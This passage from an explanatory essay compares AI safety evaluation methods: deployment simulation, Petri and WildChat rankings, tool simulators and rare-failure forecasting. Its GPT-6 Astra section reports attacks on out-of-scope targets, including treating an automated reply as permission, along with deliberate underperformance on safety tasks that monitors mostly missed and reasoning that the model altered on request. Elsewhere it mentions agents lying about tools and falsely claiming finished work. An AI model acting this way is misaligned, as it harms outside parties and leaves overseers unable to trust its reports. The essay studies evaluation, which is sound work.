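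The live measurements in the later system cards are better in this respect because OpenAI grades responses against its safety policies rather than by whether users liked them. They can still detect only the failures those policies describe. Tests with simulated users also miss failures that the grader has no category for, but the tester can add a category and regrade the old transcripts. Petri, which came out about six months after the GPT-4o update, scores sycophancy. Had it been available earlier, a few hundred of its conversations might have revealed the problem before the release.

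## Do different tests rank models in the same order?

A test can rank models correctly even if its failure rates are inaccurate. Checking its ranking against production traffic requires a developer's private data, but anyone can check whether two very different tests rank models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made such a comparison at OpenAI. They used deployment simulation, but took the conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's own traffic. Fifteen models from four developers each wrote a new final response to 10,000 of these conversations, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. The grader had no fixed list of failures, because developers differ on what content is acceptable. A model's score was the share of its responses judged to contain anything misaligned.

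Eleven of the 15 models also appeared in a chart of Petri scores that Jan Leike of Anthropic published in January 2026. The two orders were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Both tests ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models the same way. If there were no ties, the correlation implies that both mismatches involve the same model, which is two places higher in one order than in the other. Some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred which models they were from the release dates.

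The agreement is surprising because the conversations have so little in common. Petri's are long and built around high-stakes situations. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

### What could produce such close agreement?

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that ordinary chat reveals the same tendencies that Petri tests for. A model that bluffs about a homework question might also be more likely to deceive its developer when a scenario gives it a reason to. The other is that Petri's total score mostly reflects common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, rather than rare, severe misbehaviour. In that case, the agreement would show only that both tests measure a model's general quality.

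The WildChat score must consist almost entirely of common faults, because a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 responses would appear, on average, only 0.5 times in 10,000 responses. So if ordinary chat reveals severe tendencies, it does so indirectly, because models with many small faults also tend to have serious ones.

Newer models do better on both tests, which could also be enough to explain the similar order. In the same way, ranking schoolchildren by shoe size and by vocabulary would give similar orders, because both increase with age.

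If release date were the only link between the tests, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of each test's correlation with release date. To reach 0.973, each test would have to correlate with release date at about 0.986, so the newest model would nearly always have to be the best. Sheahan and Carroll don't report these correlations, but the standard partial correlation formula gives the agreement that would remain after allowing for release date.

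| Correlation of each test with release date | Correlation between the tests, allowing for date |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 0.32 |

A shared trend could therefore explain anything from a modest part of the agreement to nearly all of it. With only 11 models, even the exact correlations would leave much doubt. The developer is another confounder, because one company's models may do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to the tendencies Petri is meant to measure.

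The most informative pairs are those in which the newer model did worse on one of the tests. If it also did worse on the other, improvement over time can't explain why the tests agree. Developers also most need to know about these cases, because without a test they would guess that the newer model is safer. A larger study could compare models that the same developer released within a few months of each other.

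Petri scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, so it should also be possible to separate common faults from severe ones. A researcher could total the scores for deception, self-preservation and undermining oversight separately from those for common faults, then compare models with similar common-fault totals. If the WildChat order still matched the order of the severe totals, ordinary chats would provide some information about severe misbehaviour. Otherwise, common faults would better explain the original match. The severe scores would be noisy, so the test would need many more scenarios. It would also need a separate grader for each total, because a grader that has just flagged several small faults may judge the rest of the transcript more harshly.

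Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The close match with Petri's ranking is more reassuring, because a strong bias in the WildChat grades would have moved OpenAI's models up in the WildChat ranking but not in Petri's.

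### How well did WildChat match production?

For its own models, OpenAI could also compare the WildChat results with production traffic. Williams and colleagues report this comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Sheahan and Carroll's blog post adds o3 and GPT-5. Both analyses used about 100,000 WildChat conversations per model and graded specific categories of failure.

In the three-model comparison, predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations. In the five-model comparison, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately within each of 18 categories, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57. For five models, a correlation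 of 0.6 means that 7 of the 10 pairs are in the right order, which is similar to the 63.9% in the three-model comparison.

WildChat agreed with Petri on the order of 96% of model pairs, but with production on only about two-thirds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildChat because the production figures cover closely related models and one kind of failure at a time, and both make the order harder to get right. A shared trend also helps less, because newer models did not steadily improve in production. For example, hateful responses went from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, then 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. For a developer comparing a model with its successor, the 63.9% agreement with production is probably a better guide to WildChat's accuracy than the agreement with Petri.

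The largest errors were in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Few WildChat conversations involve an agent. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, but a few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking, one of the six categories, about as often on WildChat as in production.

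Outside researchers would also lack the models' full reasoning, which developers generally keep private. In the five-model comparison, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. A bigger uncertainty is whether any of these results apply to other developers' models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. No published production data supports the ranking of the 15 models from four developers.

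### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, two groups compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked them in opposite orders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at the third severity level or above and Sol received 73. The third level covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as bypassing an access control. If the flags are independent and both models did the same number of tasks, Astra's true flag rate is probably between 31% and 70% of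 Sol's.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models attack outside targets when asked only to complete a security exercise. Petri simulated everything, so no real system was at risk. The institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5.

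OpenAI had run its own staged security test, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Astra did better on this test.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags per 100,000 replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 63 | 135 |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack the infrastructure (OpenAI) | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a completed attack on an outside target (UK AISI) | 29.2% | 6.3% |

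The figures in the bottom row come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it was given fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Some accounts give Astra's rate as 12% instead of 29.2%. The 12% comes from early UK AISI results in OpenAI's system card. In those tests, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. The 29.2% comes from the report that UK AISI published later in September. That figure counts only completed attacks, so a looser definition is unlikely to explain the increase. The two sets of runs probably used different scenarios or settings, so neither figure is a correction of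 the other.

### Why did the order reverse?

The two organisations tested different situations, and each model could be safer in some of them. OpenAI's employees mostly gave Codex ordinary programming work, while UK AISI put the models in a security exercise with unclear limits. If we treat a serious flag and a completed attack as equally bad, Astra would be the worse model overall only when more than about 1 task in 320 resembled the security exercise. An attack on an outsider is probably worse than most of the flagged behaviour, which would lower that threshold.

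Skill may also have affected UK AISI's result, because a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. If both models had attempted one in 32% of runs (an invented figure), success rates of about 91% for Astra and 20% for Sol would produce their scores of 29.2% and 6.3%. A large difference in skill is plausible, because Astra solved a very difficult simulated network in every completed run while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But skill can't easily explain the whole gap, since UK AISI says Astra also carried out more attack activity in general, such as deceiving simulated developers.

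The gap between Astra and Sol depends partly on how the test answered requests for permission. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A clear refusal might have stopped some of Astra's attacks but would have made no difference to Sol's. UK AISI could measure the effect by repeating the runs with a reply that refuses permission.

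UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacked only because it had recognised that the targets were fake, it might not attack real ones, so the test could make it look worse than it is. In OpenAI's infrastructure test, the same awareness could make Astra look better than it is, because a model that recognised an obvious trap would have a reason to avoid it.

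OpenAI's flag counts depend on how much its monitor catches. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra altered its written reasoning on request in 60.9% of test cases and Sol in 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, later reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this underperformance.

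Missed cases could explain the whole difference in flags only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as bypassing an access control, which leave a record whatever the model writes in its reasoning. It is more plausible for deliberate underperformance, which can look like an ordinary failure. Human review of a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model would show how much the monitor misses, but the rates are so low that reviewers would need to read thousands of tasks.

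*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* claims that milder flags were about as common with Astra as with Sol, and argues that OpenAI's results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which training removes particular misbehaviours but leaves the underlying tendency. A model trained this way could easily do well in one security test and badly in another. But the post goes too far in saying that the pattern is difficult to explain by other means, because differences in task, skill and permission could also explain it. Testing the claim would require new scenarios that tempt the model in ways its training probably didn't cover.

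A rank correlation of 0.973 allows for two reversed pairs, so one doesn't contradict it. UK AISI also used Petri to study one kind of misbehaviour, so Astra could still do better than Sol on Petri's full set of scenarios. That would fit the explanation that common faults dominate the total, because a model could improve on most dimensions and get worse on one of the most dangerous. A developer who relied on the total would then release the new model as safer without noticing that it had got worse on that dimension.

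## What can be predicted for agents with tools and for very rare failures?

Deployment simulation is harder for agents than for chatbots because agents also edit files, run programs and call other services. An agent's next action depends on the result of its last one, but the record of an old session contains results only for the actions the old model took.

Say an employee asked a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent ran it, read the error message and edited one file. In the replay, the new model starts by opening a settings file that the old one never opened, so the record doesn't show what was in it. The tester could let the new model use the real files and services, but these have since changed, and the bug may be gone. An unreleased model with live access could also leak data or damage something, which is the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues consider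 it infeasible in practice to reconstruct everything outside the conversation exactly, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

The alternative is to have an AI model make up the tools' results, as Petri does. Williams and colleagues did this but gave the model, the tool simulator, four sources to work from. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex.

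The tool simulator can draw on the record of the original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can return a plausible variation. It can also reproduce failures from the record, such as a brief service outage. This may be important because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. For example, an agent that can't reach a database may invent the figures it was supposed to look up.

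The tool simulator also has a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time. The copy is in a container, an isolated environment where the simulator can run the new model's commands and return the real results, provided the commands don't depend on the network or anything else outside the container. For other calls, the simulator can search a database of tool calls and results from other sessions to see what a tool's output normally looks like. It also has read-only access to network services, so it can check what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

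The researchers measured realism with a win rate like the one for Petri's coding audits. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, the real one by GPT-5.4 and one by GPT-5.5 with simulated tools. With all four sources, the rate at which it picked the simulated continuation as the real one rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, about the level of guessing. Each source seemed to help by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

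### Does a realistic simulation give accurate forecasts?

A win rate of 49.5% shows that this discriminator could not reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones. Over eight rounds, AI agents had alternately improved the instructions for the tool simulator and the discriminator, so the test was not an easy one. But the simulator's instructions may have been tuned to avoid the faults that this discriminator detects, and another model might detect others. The two continuations also came from different models. If the discriminator rated GPT-5.5's way of working as more natural than GPT-5.4's, this could have hidden some faults in the simulated results.

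An average win rate near 50% can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose half the tasks were short and half were long. If the discriminator picked the simulated session as the real one in 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, the win rate would be 50%, even though the long simulations were easy to spot. Long tasks are probably harder to simulate because errors accumulate. If each simulated result had a 0.1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, about 26% of tasks with 300 tool calls would contain a contradiction.

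Rare failures are a more serious problem. Suppose one real session in 1,000 contains an unusual event, such as a password left in a file, and agents misbehave only in those sessions. If the tool simulator never produced this event but was otherwise perfect, the discriminator could have an advantage in only one comparison in 1,000. The win rate would fall from 50% to no lower than 49.95%, yet the simulation would predict no misbehaviour. A less realistic simulation that included the password could give a better forecast.

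Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions with simulated tools, each kind of misalignment was about as common as in the real sessions. This is better evidence than the win rate, but it is also the easiest case, because a model is likely to repeat many of its own calls, and the tool simulator can then copy the original results. The original record is less useful when a new model takes a substantially different path, as Williams and colleagues note, but developers most need forecasts for this kind of new behaviour.

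They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but do not report how often it misbehaved when employees used it. There is therefore good evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but no one has yet tested how accurate the forecasts are for a new agent. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so it could underrepresent work on live services, where an agent's mistakes may do more damage than in a single codebase.

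Agent tests can also overstate how often failures happen in deployment. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an OpenAI study in which models with more metagaming followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. If an agent ignores a warning because it thinks the situation is artificial, the test will overstate how often it would ignore warnings in real work.

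### What does a test with no failures show?

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a failure that is rare enough. If a failure has probability *p* in each test, the chance that *N* independent tests contain none is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *N*, it is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

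The last column of the table applies the bound to a service that gives 700 million responses a week.

| Tests, none with a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 2.1 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 2,100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 70 |

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. The developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

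The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test, so the 0.3% upper bound from a thousand adversarial conversations without a failure doesn't apply to all traffic. It also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to about 6/*N*.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test without failures can still help predict them, because some prompts come closer to producing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures in much larger deployments. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Anthropic's models.

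A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two prompts on the first attempt, even though it would comply with one of them once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones.

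Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the riskiest prompts the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If *ψₙ* is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*:

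log(1/*n*) = *aψₙ* + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the rest are forecasts.

| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
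| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |

No prompt in the test had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, so a developer who sampled one response per prompt would probably have seen no failures. But a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers then used a small set of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

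Across all sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This is an advantage for safety testing, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

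In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this takes little computation, but the model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted any response that contained a key term, which required at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts of whether it would exceed 50% were correct three times out of four.

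A failure that is unlikely on any one prompt can also become likely across many. If a model responds once to each of 100,000 prompts, and each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this overall risk from 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

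All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers guaranteed this in their experiments by splitting a single collection of prompts into two sets. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's responses, but real attackers would. The largest deployment they simulated was less than 10,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of prompts a day.

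The straight line can fail even when both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. In the invented example, suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is 1.7%, although the true figure is probably about 50%.

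### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Extrapolation requires accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed with a form of importance sampling. While the earlier examples of importance sampling used hard conversations more often than they occur in deployment, Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample harmful responses to it more often than the model would normally produce them.

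The researchers first create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, much as Anthropic did to suppress a model's recognition of tests. They then collect the unsafe version's responses and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

For example, the unsafe version might respond harmfully half the time, with each harmful response 5,000 times as likely as from the original model. In 500 responses, about 250 would be harmful, and each would count as 1/5,000 of a failure. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had taken 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of finding no failures.

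In practice, the weights vary, and a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. For instance, the unsafe version can write only the beginning of a response, and the original writes the rest. On harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those that ordinary sampling produced with 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method also did at least as well as ordinary sampling on questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts.

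The study also shows how much a test with one response per prompt can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with published weights.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in one attempt | In at least one of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
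| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the grader. If it wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, a faultless model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's result suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least for its responses, because one in 50,000 would be enough to produce the whole 17.9%.

The exact wording of a request also affects how likely a harmful response is. Angell and colleagues had another AI model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

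To forecast the risk from new prompts, the researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. If *F* is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *Fⁿ*. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 new prompts will. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests they had already measured.

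The lowest estimates have not been checked either. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling only for requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. They estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful response to one request at 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling can't confirm.

Another problem is that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method, tested on a small Qwen model, that mixes the original with a less safe version and extrapolates back to the original. A reader's comment on the post explains that this could go wrong if the less safe version insults people by calling them "numbskull", while the original, when it insults anyone, says "buffoon". As the tester reduces the share of the less safe version, "numbskull" becomes rarer, and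 the extrapolation may put the rate of insults at one in a million no matter how often the original says "buffoon".

In theory, Angell and colleagues' sample weights correct for such differences, provided the unsafe version can produce every response the original can. In a few hundred samples, however, the unsafe version may never say "buffoon", and the estimate will usually be too low. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers usually don't have.

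So far they have tested only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before responding. They propose extending the method to conversations by having a simulated user write the messages between the model's responses. The weight of a conversation would be the product of the weights of its responses, so a few conversations could easily dominate the estimate. The estimate would also depend on how realistically the simulated user reacts.

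### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest extending deployment simulation to rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results. OpenAI's LASER tool (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluations.

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million responses, and a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, including those that contain 90% of the failures. If the developer grades 100,000 responses from the risky conversations, about nine will be failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random sample of the same size. Multiplying the failure rate in risky conversations by their 1% share gives their contribution to the overall rate, which is 0.9 failures per million responses.

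As in the earlier example of reweighting, most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary conversations. If the developer also grades 100,000 responses from the other 99% and finds no failures, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound of 30 failures per million. The known risk is 0.9 per million, but the total could be more than 30 times as high. Grading more of the risky conversations won't reduce this uncertainty. The developer would have to grade millions of apparently safe ones or have some other reason to trust the classifier.

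Searching for unusual inputs has a similar limit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that, on very small models, two methods that oversampled inputs likely to trigger the rare output scored much better on average than always guessing the same probability. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this kind of search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs. The estimate then falls to zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

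### When a model gains new abilities

Tail extrapolation and oversampling both assume that the test includes at least a few examples related to the failure. This assumption is weakest when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. If earlier agents could work for only an hour, for instance, the old sessions contain no example of what happens when a user leaves an agent running for a week. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even oversampling wouldn't be enough if old conversations don't bring out the risks of new abilities.

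A larger sample of old sessions wouldn't reveal failures that occur only in new kinds of work. If a new failure occurs in 1% of week-long tasks and the test includes no such tasks, 30 million old sessions without a failure would suggest a rate of at most one in 10 million. That limit would be correct only for the old kind of work. Tool simulation has the same weakness, because a database of past results can't show how a service would respond to actions that no earlier agent attempted.

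Developers can search for such failures directly by writing new scenarios or by using AI agents to look for weaknesses. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI says that what these agents find depends on their methods, access and resources. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and still miss others because it covered the wrong cases. To estimate how often a new ability will lead to a new kind of failure, a developer also needs to know how often people will use that ability, and there are no records of that before release.

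## How should a developer weigh simulated tests against field data?

Field data should not always overrule a simulated score when the two disagree. The data come from the people a developer wants to protect, but they arrive late and leave out many of the model's users.

### What field data miss

A failure appears in field data only after someone has encountered it. Suppose a service gives 700 million responses a week, and an update adds 10 serious failures per 100,000 responses, or 70,000 a week. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's failure rates in production from one to three weeks after its release. A developer who waited for such a measurement would learn of the increase after about 210,000 additional failures.

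The traffic the study graded also excludes business accounts, coding agents, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history) and the API (through which other companies build the model into their own products). Some of these exclusions have good reasons, especially privacy, but they could bias the measured failure rate. For example, someone who wants help with something shameful or illegal has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat. If such chats made up 10% of conversations and went wrong five times as often as the rest (invented figures), the true failure rate would be 40% higher than the measured one.

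Users' reports fill few of these gaps. People complain about failures that annoy them, such as needless refusals. Someone who obtained weapon instructions will not report it, and someone whose delusion the model encouraged may be pleased with the conversation. Developers often learn of the worst harm from the courts or the press instead. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, mentions at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations, and at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o. Such links don't establish that the chatbot caused the harm, and lawsuits come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

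Even a complete record of deployment traffic would show how the model responded but not what happened to users afterwards. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term temporal collapse for mistaking short-term performance for a lasting effect. Two weeks of graded responses can't show whether a user became more isolated over the following six months.

Outsiders have no access to production traffic, but they can test the released product. The Common Sense Media Youth AI Safety Institute did this with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Clinical experts had identified 201 of the prompts as needing crisis resources. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the share of responses to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. The share naming any medical resource fell from 77% to 74%,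 a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be chance.

Tests of this kind include the product's safeguards, which OpenAI leaves out of its simulated self-harm tests. The institute received only four alerts to parents in several weeks of testing. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, but the institute had also tested accounts linked for longer. These are still test conversations, so they don't show how often real teenagers miss a referral.

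### Matching the evidence to the decision

Developers should decide what they need to know before choosing a test. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells evaluators to start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results (reported in Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also warns that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective or changing tasks and those involving people, which describes most conversations with someone in distress.

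| What the developer needs to know | Evidence to rely on most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can a determined person get dangerous help? | Adversarial simulation with repeated attempts | Doesn't show how many people will try |
| How often will ordinary users meet a known failure? | Replay of a representative sample | Reflects past users |
| Has the new model made things worse? | Staged release and live experiments | Needs many responses when failures are rare |
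| What has nobody thought to test? | Incidents and users' reports | Someone may already have been harmed |

OpenAI similarly keeps adversarial tests for rare but severe risks and uses deployment simulation for failures common enough to appear in a sample. In its experiments, the simulation couldn't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 3,500 times a week on a service with 700 million weekly responses.

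Between 3.7 and 5.6 of every 100,000 production responses from the four models that Williams and colleagues studied were disallowed self-harm responses. That is at least seven times OpenAI's detection limit for replays, so a replay can estimate the overall rate. It can't measure a much rarer failure within that category, such as helping a person who returns every night to refine a plan for suicide. Adversarial simulation is better for testing that failure, even though its score doesn't measure how often the failure happens in deployment.

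A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first. With 1% of traffic, the example service would produce a million responses a day from the new model. Under the simplest assumptions (independent responses and a perfect grader), a live comparison would probably detect a rise from 5 to 15 failures per 100,000 after about four hours and 16 additional bad responses. A rise from 5 to 5.33 would take about 75 days and 250 additional bad responses. Staged release can therefore catch a large, general increase quickly and with few additional bad responses, but it takes much longer to catch an increase confined to a small group.

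Incidents are most useful when a developer turns them into tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, the company then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it attacked outside targets more often than Sol in UK AISI's security exercise. A test modelled on one incident can show that a developer has dealt with that pattern of behaviour, but the model may still fail in a similar way when the situation is slightly different.

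### How much should a test result change the estimate?

Suppose a developer somehow knows that an update will change the rate of a failure substantially, but not in which direction. Experience with earlier updates suggests a 20% chance that the rate will rise and an 80% chance that it will fall. A test then predicts a rise. If the test is right with probability *a*, and *π* is the initial chance of a rise, Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

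chance of a rise = *aπ* / [*aπ* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *π*)]

In OpenAI's study, Challenging Prompts was right about 7 of 13 large changes, and deployment simulation was right about 12. The chance of a rise goes from 20% to only 23% with *a* at 7/13, but to 75% with *a* at 12/13.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose releasing a model with a real increase would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The developer should then delay whenever the chance of an increase is above about 9%. The initial 20% is already above that threshold, so a predicted increase would not change the decision. A predicted fall from the more accurate test could change it, because the chance of an increase would drop to 2%. After the same prediction from the less accurate test, the chance would still be 18%, so the developer should delay whatever that test predicts.

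The calculation rests on very few cases. The 95% range for deployment simulation's accuracy is 67% to 99%, so the chance that a predicted rise is real could be anywhere from 33% to 95%. For Challenging Prompts, that chance could be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

It also assumes that a test predicts rises and falls equally well. Of the 13 large changes, eight were rises and five were falls. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted five of the rises, but it also predicted a rise for two of the falls. At those rates, its prediction of a rise increases the chance of one from 20% to 28%. Deployment simulation correctly predicted seven of the rises and did not predict a rise for any of the falls. Those rates would make its prediction of a rise certain to be correct, but five falls are far too few to justify that certainty. Adding half a success and half a failure to each count, as Williams and colleagues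 did to avoid zero rates, gives a 71% chance instead.

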